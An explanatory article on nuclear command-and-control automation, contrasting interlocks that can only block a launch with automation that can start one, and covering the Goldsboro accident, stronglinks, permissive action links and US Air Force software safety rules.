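# Safety Interlocks and Automated Launch: Automation That Can Block Nuclear Use but Never Start It

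## What is the difference between blocking a nuclear launch and starting one?

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the network of people, procedures and equipment that a government uses to detect a possible attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and send orders to its forces. The US network has about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Machines do much of the work, including processing radar and satellite data, relaying messages, and keeping electrical energy away from a warhead's detonators until certain conditions are met.

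Blocking automation can only prevent, delay or cancel a step towards nuclear use. Its basic unit is the interlock, a device or rule that withholds an action until stated conditions are met. Initiating automation can take a step towards nuclear use that no human has ordered. Both kinds can run on the same sensors and computers, but they differ in how the machine's output combines with the human order.

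### From warning to detonation

Public accounts of the chain are most detailed for the United States, where it begins with warning. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of an official handbook, divides warning into four steps. Surveillance sensors detect an event, and correlation combines their data with intelligence. Automated displays then present the warning, and staff confirm it by voice with the sensor sites. Finally, the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace defence command, assesses whether an attack on North America is under way. The aim is to have two sources that rest on different physics, typically infrared satellites and radar, so that the assessment does not depend on a single instrument that may be faulty. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, calls the existing technology semi-automated,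 which is apt because machines detect and track while people confirm the result.

The next step is deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. In its paper on launch authority, the Congressional Research Service describes an emergency conference at which the defence secretary and senior officers give the president an assessment and a set of options. Only the president can authorise use. He needs nobody's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule him. A missile from Russia takes around 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine close to the US coast takes perhaps half that, so some analysts estimate that he would have under 10 minutes to consider the options and decide. He may also choose to wait. Automation can also be used at this stage, in the software that compiles the information and prepares the options. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control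 & Communications (NC3)*, contrast the single decision-maker in Washington and Moscow with the collective bodies that oversee nuclear weapons in India and Pakistan.

To order a strike, the president identifies himself with codes that he reportedly carries on a card, and passes the order to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for nuclear forces. The order reaches missile silos, bombers and submarines as an emergency action message (Cortino and Murphy, 2026, *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*). Machines can relay the message and check that it is authentic.

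In *Loose Cannons*, Blair (2020) recalls a night at the height of the Cold War when he and a crewmate were on alert in an underground launch centre in Montana. An emergency message from the Pentagon ordered them to get ready to fire dozens of missiles. Launch-control equipment sits between being ready to fire and firing. Some weapons also have permissive action links, coded locks that prevent arming until someone enters the right code.

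A launched warhead still has to arm before it can detonate. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, another chapter of the same handbook, each modern firing set contains two independent switches, called stronglinks, both of which have to operate. One responds only to a signal that a human must enter and that the weapon cannot store, and the other responds only to the weapon's expected flight path.

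Automation can therefore sit at every link. In the published American design, though, no machine supplies the order.

### Always and never

A US nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it and must never detonate in any other circumstances. This is what the Department of Defense means by keeping weapons safe, secure and under control. Cortino and Murphy apply the same two requirements to the command system, which must always let operators carry out a presidential order, whatever the conditions, and must never allow a launch or detonation that is accidental or lacks presidential authority. According to an article in the online defence journal War on the Rocks, the scholar Peter Feaver named this the "always/never" dilemma.

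Preventing wrongful use while ensuring that a genuine order is carried out is a dilemma because both depend on the same parts. A code, a second crew member or a flight-path sensor makes wrongful use harder, but each is also one more thing that can go wrong when the order is genuine. The Department of Defense distinguishes reliability, which concerns what must work, from safety, which concerns how things fail.

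Each demand has its own error. A false launch is one that nobody validly ordered, and a false block stops a validly ordered launch.

A false launch, as defined here, does not include a launch validly ordered in response to a false warning. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had fired several intercontinental missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a malfunction because he thought the number suspiciously low and ground radars had not detected the missiles. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Depp and Scharre, 2024) describes this as a case of human judgement catching what the machine had missed. If Soviet leaders had believed the alarm and ordered retaliation, the result would have been a catastrophe, but not a false launch, because the order would have been valid. An interlock that checks only whether an order is authentic would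 not have stopped it. The United States also had several false warnings during the Cold War, according to analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service.

### The distinction in logic

Suppose a launch depends on two inputs, a valid human order and a signal from a machine. An interlock combines them with AND, so a launch requires both the order and the machine's permission. Automation that can start a launch combines them with OR, so either the order or the machine's trigger is enough.

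| Valid human order? | Machine's signal? | Interlock: order AND permission | Initiating automation: order OR trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No launch | No launch |
| No | Yes | No launch | Launch (false launch) |
| Yes | No | No launch (false block) | Launch |
| Yes | Yes | Launch | Launch |

The columns differ only when one input is present without the other. If the machine's signal comes on without a valid order, the interlock does nothing and the initiating system fires. If a valid order arrives without the machine's signal, the interlock blocks it and the initiating system lets it through.

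If H is the human order and M is the machine's signal, an interlock allows a launch only when "H AND M" is true. This implies H, so a human ordered every launch that passes the interlock. A trigger launches when "H OR M" is true, which keeps every human-ordered launch and adds those that only the machine signals. Fitting an interlock therefore cannot create a false launch, however badly the machine performs, and its errors are all false blocks. A trigger can never stop a valid order, so its errors are all false launches.

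The same asymmetry appears when the machine breaks. A trigger whose signal sticks at "yes" launches the weapon, whereas an interlock stuck at "yes" leaves the human order as the only condition for launch, as it was before the interlock was installed. The weapon may still be less safe than before if people dropped other precautions because they trusted the interlock.

Real chains have many links, and a weapon normally has to pass all of them, so the links work like conditions joined by AND, as the two stronglinks do. An OR at one link bypasses that link but leaves the others in place. Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system of the 1980s, reportedly bypasses the normal chain of command and gives launch authority to a junior officer on duty, who still has to act. Systems like this count as initiating automation even with a person further down the chain, because the machine completes a step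 that would otherwise need a superior's order.

### Fail-safe and fail-deadly

Designers have to choose what happens to the machine's signal when power fails or contact is lost, because the truth table does not settle it. In a fail-safe design, a fault or loss of contact leaves the weapon unusable. In a fail-deadly design, loss of command or contact leads towards retaliation.

A microwave oven has an interlock on its door. While the door is open, the power circuit stays broken and pressing the start button has no effect. Closing the door does not start the oven, because the circuit uses AND logic and somebody must also press the button. If a wire in the door switch comes loose, the fault is fail-safe because the circuit stays broken and the oven cannot run.

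A dead man's switch on a train is an interlock, even though it acts when a signal disappears. The train keeps moving only if it has power AND the driver holds down a pedal or handle. If he faints and lets go, the brakes come on, although nobody has ordered the train to stop. The design is fail-safe because stopping is nearly always the safe outcome for a train.

Whether a dead man's switch is safe depends on what it does when it is released. When the same mechanism is used for nuclear retaliation, commanders keep sending a signal, and the system moves towards launch if the signal stops. Launch then follows from either an order or the loss of contact. This design is called fail-deadly, and its weakness is that a cut cable or a dead radio can produce the same silence as the destruction of the capital.

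Writers on nuclear policy use "fail-safe" more loosely than engineers do. Depp and Scharre call Perimeter a "failsafe", meaning a backup that guarantees retaliation if the leadership dies, but engineers would call such a system fail-deadly. The European Leadership Network's *Guarding the unthinkable* (2025) uses "fail-safe" for nuclear safety, security and reliability mechanisms as a whole. Because reliability is the "always" half of the requirement, a "fail-safe review" in this sense may well recommend making weapons easier to use when properly ordered.

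### Where the human stands

Most public debate about automation and nuclear weapons uses different terms, based on where the human is in relation to "the loop". The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) sets out three positions, starting from a definition the Pentagon adopted in 2012 for weapons in general. A human is in the loop when the system cannot engage a target until an operator has selected and authorised it. A human on the loop supervises the system and can step in to stop an automated action. When the human is out of the loop, the system runs without human authorisation or supervision. Cortino and Murphy call this last arrangement "autonomous" command and control, meaning a system that executes operations without human input.

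The same logic applies to these positions. With a person in the loop, a human order is a necessary condition for the action. With a person on the loop, the machine's signal leads to the action unless the person vetoes it, so the roles are reversed and the person serves as the interlock. If the supervisor is asleep, cut off or too slow to veto, the action goes ahead as if they had consented.

A "human in the loop" requirement rules out a machine that launches by itself, but it does not settle whether a machine may block a launch that a human has ordered. A weapon can meet the requirement with or without interlocks.

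The phrase also doesn't guarantee that the human contributes anything. In 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the opening phases of the Iraq war. Depp and Scharre point out that humans were in the loop both times but were not effectively in control, because they did not fully understand the automation they were running. People also tend to overtrust machines, which researchers call automation bias. In the notation above, an operator who approves whatever the machine recommends makes H equal to M, so "H AND M" reduces to M even though human approval is still formally required.

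### Written rules and learned systems

The difference between blocking a launch and starting one does not depend on how the machine arrives at its signal. In rule-based automation, engineers write the conditions in advance, such as a matching code, a closed switch, or a set number of minutes having passed. In learned AI, developers fit a model to many examples. The conditions for each answer emerge from that fitting, and often nobody can fully state them afterwards.

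Dumbacher writes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that most current US upgrades replace analogue equipment with digital and do not necessarily add machine learning. She names planning, the integration of intelligence data, and early warning as the likely exceptions. Saltini and colleagues similarly expect AI to be used mainly in warning and decision support, with a secondary role in targeting. They think it highly likely that integration has begun, pointing partly to agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic test models with US nuclear agencies and laboratories. This is thin evidence, since the agreements they describe concern research and risk assessment, not command systems.

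Both simple automation and machine learning can block or start a launch, depending on where the output goes. Even a simple timer can start a launch if it is wired as a trigger. Perimeter, as Depp and Scharre describe it, needs no learning to pass authority down once sensors report a nuclear attack and a fixed waiting period runs out. A large neural network cannot launch anything if its only output is permission and a launch also requires a human order. It may block launches wrongly, in ways its designers failed to foresee, but its mistakes cannot start one.

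The guarantee holds only if the output has no other route to the weapon or to the person who gives the order. The route to that person is harder to close with learned systems, given where they are likely to be used. Depp and Scharre imagine an algorithm that recognises a missile being fuelled. If its display reads "fueling", an analyst may look for more information, whereas "preparing to launch" already includes a conclusion that the context may not support. The algorithm cannot launch a weapon in either case, but its choice of label could help bring about a valid order. A model that both gated a launch and summarised the warning for the president would be an interlock and an adviser, and the AND would constrain it only as an interlock.

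## How do the interlocks inside a nuclear weapon work?

The interlocks inside a US nuclear weapon are mostly simple physical parts, such as barriers, switches and components that melt. Early weapons hardly needed them, because crews kept the nuclear core separate from the high explosive that compresses it. Plummer and Greenwood (1998), in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, call this the ultimate in detonation safety, since no nuclear weapon existed until someone assembled it. When a bomber carrying a bomb crashed near Albuquerque in 1950, a nuclear explosion was impossible because the core was not inside the bomb.

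But inserting the core took time, and Cold War planners wanted weapons that were ready at once. Wolfgang (2012) also points out in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* that no one can realistically insert a core into a missile warhead in flight. In the late 1950s the United States therefore turned to sealed-pit weapons, in which the core, or pit, sits permanently inside its explosive. Because the core was no longer kept apart from the explosive, these weapons had to rely on switches to prevent an accidental nuclear detonation.

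Opinions differed on how well the interlocks prevented accidental detonation. According to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), a collection of declassified documents, the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1958 called this risk a "negligible factor". A year later, analysts at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the safety of the complete weapon, wrote that the need for readiness made safety "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages".

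### Two bombs over Goldsboro

Around midnight on 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber on airborne alert over the Atlantic began leaking fuel from its right wing. It was carrying two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs, each yielding about 4 megatons. *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base* (Bickelman, 1961) records that the aircraft lost 37,000 pounds of fuel in two minutes. The pilot was checking his control of the plane before landing when it broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Five of the eight men aboard survived. The crew reported that all the weapon switches were in the safe position when they bailed out.

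A Mark 39 armed in stages after its crew released it. The release pulled out rods that started a generator, which gave the bomb its own power. A pressure switch then responded to altitude, a parachute opened, a timer ran and batteries came on. The impact closed a switch that sent the firing signal. The accident reproduced this entire sequence in one of the two bombs. The twisting airframe pulled out the safing pins, which the crew could normally remove with a cord from the cockpit, and the fall triggered the remaining steps.

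The arm/safe switch inside that bomb prevented it from detonating. The crew controlled the switch from the cockpit and had left it at "safe". The other bomb fell without a parachute and broke apart deep in the ground. Bickelman and his colleagues took apart what they recovered and found the following.

| Part | Bomb with parachute | Free-falling bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Arming rods | Came out | Came out |
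| Parachute | Opened | Did not open |
| Timer | Ran its full cycle | Stopped on impact after 12 to 15 seconds |
| High-voltage battery | Fired | Did not fire |
| Arm/safe switch | Stayed at "safe" | Indicator showed "arm", but the contacts apparently never moved there |

Bickelman concluded that Sandia's components had performed as expected in a bomb that left the aircraft in a safe condition. In 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapon safety at Sandia, judged the same events much more harshly. He wrote that only "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the country and a major catastrophe. Montana Public Radio (2013) quotes his judgment that the bomb "did not possess adequate safety" for airborne alert in the B-52. The two assessments are compatible because the last safeguard worked as its designers intended, but there was no other safeguard behind it.

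The switch also had a poor record. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes an internal Sandia film in which safety engineers mention some 30 incidents of the same kind of switch operating unintentionally. Estimating a probability from that figure would require knowing how many switches were in service and for how long, but it does suggest that luck played a part.

Later accounts disagree about several details. According to the press report *Document reveals 1961 nuclear close call over North Carolina*, Jones counted three failures among four safety mechanisms. Robert McNamara, defence secretary at the time of the crash, said in 1983 that the bomb had gone through six of the seven steps to detonation. They presumably divided the sequence differently, and in both accounts one step remained.

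The free-falling bomb needed more than a working switch to detonate, because its timer had not finished and its high-voltage battery had not fired. William Burr's summary for the National Security Archive accepts that it was not close to detonation. Trench Art's *Too Damn Close* quotes Burr as saying that the bomb could have detonated if the shock had not also damaged the switch contacts, but that claim goes further than the evidence.

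According to a 1987 Sandia safety review quoted by Wellerstein, the same bomb's high explosive detonated on impact. People at the crash site had first assumed this because of the crater, but Bickelman's team then found the parts together in the hole, in positions that ruled out even a partial detonation of the explosive. The team's account is more reliable because they examined the wreckage, and the official summary reprinted in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) also records no explosion.

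The bomb was going through its normal firing sequence, which would have fired all the explosive charges around the core at the right moment. Wellerstein therefore dismisses as irrelevant the more general objection that a bomb of this design can hardly go off by accident because all the charges have to fire together. That objection applies when a single charge is set off at random, which had not happened here.

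### Why the safeguards gave way together

The safeguards in the Mark 39 worked as conditions joined by AND, which ought to make a wrongful detonation extremely unlikely. If three safeguards each have a one in a thousand chance of giving way, and they fail independently, the chance that all three give way is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a billion. If they are not independent, the calculation changes. For two safeguards A and B, the general rule is:

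P(A and B both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

At Goldsboro the last term was close to one, because the rods, the pressure switch and the timer all responded to the same event, the bomb leaving its aircraft and falling. Only the arm/safe switch depended on what the crew intended. Donnell's lesson is that accidents may mimic the flight environment, since a bomb goes through essentially the same motions whether a crew drops it or it falls from a broken aircraft.

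Sensing the environment is more useful when accident conditions are very different from those of real use. A missile warhead accelerates hard, leaves the atmosphere and comes back, which doesn't happen in a truck or storage bunker. Sandia's engineers developed environmental sensing devices, which keep an arming circuit open until the weapon goes through its expected flight. William Stevens, a former Sandia official whose history the National Security Archive (2022) draws on, recalled that the engineers called the devices "goofproofers" because they guarded against mistakes by weapon handlers, and that Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel.

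An accident in South Dakota in December 1964 contrasts with Goldsboro. A small rocket fired by mistake in a missile silo, and a Minuteman warhead fell 75 feet to the floor. The fall was nothing like a missile flight, and investigators found no reason to suspect that any of the warhead's electrical components had operated.

### Palomares, Thule and the numerical goals

Three days after the silo accident, a B-58 bomber slid off an icy taxiway in Indiana and caught fire, and parts of its five weapons burned. Wolfgang notes that the original designers had not anticipated such a combination of extreme cold and intense heat. He sees the accident as one reason engineers stopped designing for particular environments and looked for principles that would hold in any environment.

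On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares, in Spain. The high explosive in two of the B-52's four bombs went off when the bombs hit the ground and scattered radioactive material, and the United States shipped home about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation. On 21 January 1968 another B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule, in Greenland, and fire destroyed all four of its bombs. According to Wolfgang, the Air Force ended airborne alert the next day.

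Neither accident produced a nuclear explosion, but no switch in the firing circuit could have prevented the contamination, because impact and fire acted directly on the explosive and the plutonium. The remedy had to be in the materials, so designers later introduced insensitive high explosive, which is much less likely to detonate when struck or heated, and fire-resistant pits, which have a continuous shell to hold molten plutonium. According to the Department of Defense, some weapons cannot use insensitive explosive because it is heavier and bulkier.

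On 14 March 1968, less than eight weeks after the Thule crash, Carl Walske sent the Atomic Energy Commission a letter setting two numerical limits on premature detonation. Walske chaired the Military Liaison Committee, which set requirements for weapon development. Both limits remain in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Matters Handbook*, whose 2020 edition also lists a third, for one-point safety.

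| Situation | Highest acceptable probability of a nuclear detonation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Normal storage and operation | One in a billion per weapon lifetime | Walske letter, 1968; handbook, 2020 |
| An accident or other abnormal environment | One in a million per accident or exposure | Walske letter, 1968; handbook, 2020 |
| High explosive goes off at a single point | One in a million of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT | Handbook, 2020 |

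One-point safety applies when a bullet, a fall or a fire sets off the explosive at one place. It depends on how the explosive and the core fit together, and the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Standards, Policy, and Criteria* (1996) requires designers to achieve it without relying on a safing device. The other two limits apply only before the weapon receives the signals that prepare it for use. Once a warhead is on its way, the 1996 standards allow a much higher chance of premature detonation.

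The National Security Archive describes the 1968 goal differently, as a risk of no more than one in a million a year for a stockpile of at least 10,000 weapons. The two versions roughly agree. If 10,000 weapons each last ten years, a one in a billion chance per weapon lifetime comes to 10,000 × 10⁻⁹ ÷ 10, or one in a million a year for the stockpile. US weapons were in 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980, or about one a year, so a limit of one in a million per accident gives a similar result. These are design goals, and there have been too few accidents to measure rates this low.

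### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

Engineers had no sound way to show that a weapon with the older safety devices met Walske's limits. In the 1950s, for example, they had assumed that solder would melt in a fire and break the circuit. Plummer and Greenwood call this a fatal flaw, because safety then depended on how the accident charred the insulation and melted the solder. Tests showed that burning wires and circuit boards behave unpredictably and can carry current to the wrong place.

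Between the late 1960s and the early 1970s, Sandia developed an approach called enhanced nuclear detonation safety. It rests on isolation, incompatibility and inoperability.

**Isolation** means keeping energy away from the parts that a detonation needs. Those parts sit inside an "exclusion region", behind a barrier that blocks lightning, power surges and other stray electricity. Plummer and Greenwood observe that a perfect barrier would make the weapon perfectly safe, but it would not work. The barrier therefore needs a gate, called the stronglink, that can let energy through when the use is genuine. The stronglink is a rugged switch that stays locked through severe shock, heat and voltage.

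**Incompatibility** means that a stronglink responds only to a signal that is very unlikely to occur by accident. A switch that responds to an ordinary voltage is a poor safeguard, because aircraft and power lines are full of ordinary electricity. A stronglink instead requires a unique pattern of long and short pulses, often 24 of them. If each pulse were decided by a coin toss, the chance of producing the right pattern would be one in 2²⁴, or about one in 17 million. Stray electricity doesn't behave like a series of coin tosses, so engineers also compare each pattern with signals that occur naturally. Most stronglinks lock up after one wrong pattern, which prevents a sparking cable from producing the right one through repeated attempts.

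A modern firing set has two stronglinks. The intent stronglink requires a pattern that a human has to enter. Falling out of an aircraft does not generate that pattern, so this stronglink addresses the problem that Goldsboro exposed. The trajectory stronglink takes its pattern from environmental sensors, such as accelerometers, once the weapon has followed its expected path. Designers use a different mechanism for each stronglink so that a single flaw is less likely to open both. Plummer and Greenwood add that stronglinks have remained mechanical because mechanical parts are predictable.

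Two independent devices that each fail once in a thousand times can together meet a goal of one failure in a million. Wolfgang writes that a single device that reliable would be much harder to build and almost impossible to verify.

**Inoperability** protects against accidents severe enough to break the barrier. It relies on a weaklink, a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that fails early in a fire or crash. Designers often use the capacitor that stores energy for the detonators and make it from materials with a low melting point. A force strong enough to break open a stronglink also ruptures the weaklink first.

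Donnell defines assured safety as isolation that lasts until after the weapon is irreversibly inoperable. If the weaklink fails permanently at time t(w) and isolation ends at time t(i), the designer needs t(w) < t(i) in every credible accident. Only the order matters, so engineers do not have to predict exactly how an accident will unfold.

### One weapon in a fire

Wolfgang considers a hypothetical warhead in a road accident. Three switches separate its firing circuit from the outside of the weapon: an ordinary internal safety switch and two stronglinks. Each has at most a one in a thousand chance of wrongly letting energy through.

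In the crash, a power line falls on the wreck and the ordinary switch breaks. Current can now reach the stronglinks, but neither has received its pattern, so both stay locked unless they fail. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing and letting the current through, and they fail independently, the chance that both do is one in a million, which is the limit for accidents.

Then the truck's fuel catches fire. The stronglinks hold at first, but engineers can be confident in them only up to a certain temperature. Well before that point, the material in the capacitor melts, and the weapon permanently loses the ability to fire its detonators in the way that a nuclear explosion requires. As the fire goes on, the stronglinks may soften and the barrier may fail. Current from the power line might then get inside, but the circuit would already have stopped working.

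Wolfgang calls this a "thermal race" and compares it to putting a steel combination lock and an ice cream bar in the same fire. The comparison assumes that both get equally hot, so designers try to put the weaklink next to the stronglink. They did not always manage this in the first generation of devices.

The weapon can no longer produce a nuclear explosion, but its high explosive may still burn or detonate and spread plutonium, in which case one-point safety has to keep the nuclear yield negligible. A valid order to fire the weapon would also fail. The Department of Defense accepts this loss of reliability by defining an abnormal environment as one in which it does not expect the weapon to remain fully reliable, although the safety requirement still applies.

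New safety features reached existing weapons slowly. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a vice-president of Sandia, argued that the military should retire or refit seven air-delivered weapon systems. According to Stevens, the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission responded mostly with "delaying actions", and officials reacted angrily when Sandia's staff showed them a board of burned and crushed components. In 1998, Plummer and Greenwood reported that the oldest weapons in the stockpile still had no unique-signal stronglinks and little or no room to add them. The Department of Defense now states that all US warheads meet the safety criteria, although not every type has every available feature.

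### Locks against people

Stronglinks and weaklinks protect against accidents, while use control guards against unauthorized use by someone who has reached a weapon. The best-known use control device is the permissive action link, or PAL. In October 1961 Sandia's safety staff recommended coded controls and a rule that nobody should have access to a weapon alone. Allied troops were about to start training with American weapons in their own countries, and the staff worried about deliberate misuse. Sandia's engineers developed PALs for weapons deployed overseas.

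A PAL and an intent stronglink are easy to confuse because both require a particular input, but neither can replace the other. The stronglink guards against accidents, so its pattern has to differ from anything that lightning or a short circuit might produce, while the PAL guards against unauthorized use, so its code has to be secret. The stronglink is like a drop safety, which keeps a pistol from firing when it hits the floor, and the PAL is like a combination lock on the trigger, which keeps it from firing in the wrong hands.

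The Department of Defense's 1996 standards also treat the two problems separately. One standard requires measures to stop a weapon in an accident from producing a nuclear yield, and another requires measures against deliberate arming or launch without proper orders. The Department of the Air Force (2023) bases its design criteria on the same standards. Some parts serve both purposes. For example, a trajectory sensor keeps a stored weapon from arming, whether the threat is a fire or an intruder.

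Permissive action links (PALs) are one of several forms of use control, and not every weapon has all of them. Crews of land-based and submarine-launched missiles need a code from outside before they can launch, and bombers have a pre-arming circuit that also needs a code. Some weapons have a command disablement system, which lets a person disable essential parts without an explosion.

Some nuclear weapons have an active protection system, which senses an attempt to get at critical components and automatically damages or destroys those components. This is the simplest form of blocking automation because no human has to approve it. If the system acted by mistake during a war, it would cause a false block.

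## What may launch-control software do without a human?

Software in a US Air Force nuclear weapon system may make the weapon safe without a human, but it may not begin the steps towards using it. These rules are in the Air Force manual *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (DAFMAN 91-119, 2020), which applies to every organisation that designs, modifies or operates these systems. The manual covers software that handles data for targeting, authorising, arming, launching, releasing, monitoring or safing a nuclear weapon, and counts logic programmed into a chip as software.

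The Air Force issued the manual in March 2020 and amended it in August 2022. In June 2025, Air Force Safety Center staff were rewriting it and expected to publish the new edition later that year, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025). In July 2026, the service's publications site still carried the amended 2020 edition, so that edition is probably still in force.

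The manual's requirements for human intent begin with an authorised person's action, so a launch validly ordered on a false warning would satisfy them.

### The four surety standards

The U.S. Air Force derives its software rules from four standards that the Department of Defense sets for nuclear weapons. Each calls for "positive measures", which can be design features, procedures, physical security or coded locks. The measures must:

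1. prevent a weapon from producing a nuclear yield if it is in an accident or its crew jettisons it;
2. prevent anyone from deliberately prearming, arming, launching or releasing a weapon, except when carrying out emergency war orders or when competent authority directs it;
3. prevent inadvertent prearming, arming, launching or releasing in all normal and credible abnormal environments;
4. ensure adequate security.

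An older U.S. Air Force instruction takes the standards from a Defense Department directive of February 1984. The Air Force's *Safety Design and Evaluation Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems* (1994) later covered both hardware and software in a single manual. The software rules now have their own manual.

All four standards cover what must never happen. None requires a weapon to work when the president orders its use, so the "always" half of the requirement has to come from elsewhere.

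### Critical signals

A critical signal is an action or message that helps activate a function that readies a nuclear weapon for use, or helps disable such a function for safety. The U.S. Air Force lists seven types and, in a companion manual on hardware, limits the probability of most of them occurring by accident in normal conditions.

| Signal | What it does | Limit on the probability of an accidental occurrence |
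|---|---|---|
| Authorise | Unlocks the weapon for use, for example through a permissive action link | None given |
| Prearm | Takes the first, reversible step in using the weapon | 1 in a million per delivery vehicle over the system's lifetime |
| Arm | Readies the weapon so that a signal from its fuze will operate the firing system | 1 in 10,000 per prearmed weapon |
| Launch | Ignites the motors of a ground-launched missile | 1 in a trillion per missile over the system's lifetime |
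| Release | Separates the weapon from an aircraft | 1 in a million per weapon station over the system's lifetime if locked; 1 in 1,000 per unlocking if unlocked |
| Navigation validation | Confirms the target location before the fuze can work | 1 in 1,000 per missile |
| Safing command | Prevents launch or release, or leaves the weapon unable to detonate | None given |

For a force of 400 missiles, the limit on the probability of an accidental launch is one in 2.5 billion over the system's lifetime. Accidental safing has no such limit and would breach none of the four standards. The hardware manual also requires that no single component failure be able to authorise, prearm, arm, launch or release a weapon. The same applies to any two independent human errors or unauthorised acts before authorised nuclear actions begin.

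The office responsible for a weapon system has to trace the path of each critical signal from a person's action to the weapon and work out how each component along it could affect the signal. Under the U.S. Air Force software rules, a component counts only if it can interpret the signal, or can alter it in a way that would wrongly activate a function or stop the system from returning to a safe state. A converter that passes on an encrypted command without being able to read it does not count. Software that does count is called "nuclear critical" and normally needs independent checks before it enters service.

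The Air Force treats it as a safety problem when software produces a critical signal that nobody authorised or fails to pass on a safing command. If software fails to pass on a command to arm or launch, the Air Force generally treats that as a reliability problem, because the critical function stays off.

### Two actions to start, one to stop

The U.S. Air Force manual defines human intent as an authorised person's action to start a critical function, and requires all critical signals to originate in it. Launch and release are irreversible, so software may issue the final signal only after two distinct human affirmations, made with controls that an operator cannot set off by accident. Prearming and authorisation together meet this requirement, as do prearming and the launch or release command. An authorisation code that operators enter before the mission starts does not count as one of the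 two affirmations.

The two affirmations may come from one person. In aircraft with several crew members, the Department of the Air Force requires separate consent controls, placed apart so that crew members must act independently. It also allows a crew of one, but nobody may switch to single-person consent in flight. For ground-launched missiles, the design must prevent any one operator from transmitting the authorisation and launch commands.

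The same hardware manual comes close to banning automation that can initiate a launch in missile systems. A launch may result only from the intentional operation of the authorisation and launch control devices, and no other system may authorise a launch, start the sequence or ignite the motors. The weapon system also must not contain enough information to generate a launch until an emergency action message arrives. Under the software rules, a computer may assemble the unique prearm signal only after an operator acts, and must erase the signal after sending it.

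Stopping requires much less than starting, because a single human action must be enough to withdraw intent. The software must then cancel the critical signals it has issued and return the system to its earlier state. This must work at any point before launch or release, so authorisation, prearming, arming the rocket ignition and unlocking the release system must all be reversible.

The system may also issue a safing command by itself. The U.S. Air Force expects one when an operator withdraws intent, when the system detects a failure that could affect critical signals, or when the weapon system's status changes so that a detonation would go against human intent. In the last two cases, a person may have done nothing, so the Air Force treats the intent behind a safing command as implicit.

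Safing commands take priority over all other messages. The software must try to send one even if the weapon is about to lose power anyway. How quickly it handles other critical signals is not a safety concern. It must erase the data for those signals after use, but it doesn't have to erase the data for the safing command.

Suppose A₁ and A₂ are the two human affirmations, W is a withdrawal of intent, and F is a fault that the system detects. Up to the moment of launch or release, the software may proceed only if this is true:

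A₁ AND A₂ AND NOT (W OR F)

The machine supplies only F, so it acts purely as an interlock.

The crew's implicit intent to make the weapon safe is partly a fiction. A crew carrying out a valid order presumably wants the weapon to work, so software that issues a safing command after a fault acts against the crew's expressed wish. Presuming this intent makes more sense as a default when the system can no longer be trusted to carry the crew's commands. If that default is wrong, it causes a false block, whereas a default in favour of arming could contribute to a false launch.

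### Silence is not consent

The U.S. Air Force describes a system that automatically prearms a weapon unless the operator activates a switch as an example of a design to avoid. This would put the human on the loop, and a distracted operator or a broken switch would leave the weapon prearmed.

This is advice in the manual, which uses "should" here and "shall" for binding requirements. But one of the binding requirements has much the same effect, because it allows software to assemble the prearm signal only after operator action.

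An office that cannot meet a binding requirement may ask for a deviation. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) then requires a probabilistic risk assessment of the alternative safety measures, which must show that the overall risk is no worse than "high". The higher categories are "very high", "extreme" and "existential", and decisions to accept risks in them go through the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

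Once humans have met the requirements for intent, software may send the final irreversible signal. For instance, a bomber's crew might authorise and prearm a weapon, then leave the computer to release it at the right point. The crew has ordered the release and the computer only times it, so this is not initiating automation.

The weakness of this arrangement is the delay between the human decision and the machine's action, during which the crew may receive new orders. The permission sets no maximum delay. The Department of the Air Force partly addresses this by requiring nuclear consent to be present at the moment of release and the release lock to close again if the crew withdraws consent. On an aircraft that can release several weapons, a person must act at the time of release for each target, and the system may store that consent only if the crew gives it after reaching a set point or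 region. Ground-launched missiles seem to leave less room for automating the last step, since people have to operate the launch controls intentionally.

Automation can still prevent a nuclear detonation after the last human action, when the crew can no longer recall the bomb. A guided bomb receives its navigation validation signal after release and before it can arm. The system must withhold that signal if guidance cannot bring the bomb within its specified target boundaries. Software must also prevent arming if an error has compromised the recorded location of the weapon or its target.

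### How the software responds to faults

The U.S. Air Force wants software to detect faults whatever their cause, including broken parts, programming errors and malicious attacks. The software must start in a known safe state, and the system must treat programs as incorrectly loaded until it receives confirmation that they loaded correctly.

Each nuclear critical processor has a watchdog, a hardware timer that a working program keeps resetting. If the program freezes, the timer runs out and gives a warning, which must lead to a controlled shutdown and a return to a safe state. The software must also return to a safe state and stop passing on critical signals if it finds an unauthorised change to its own code or an unrecoverable fault that affects those signals.

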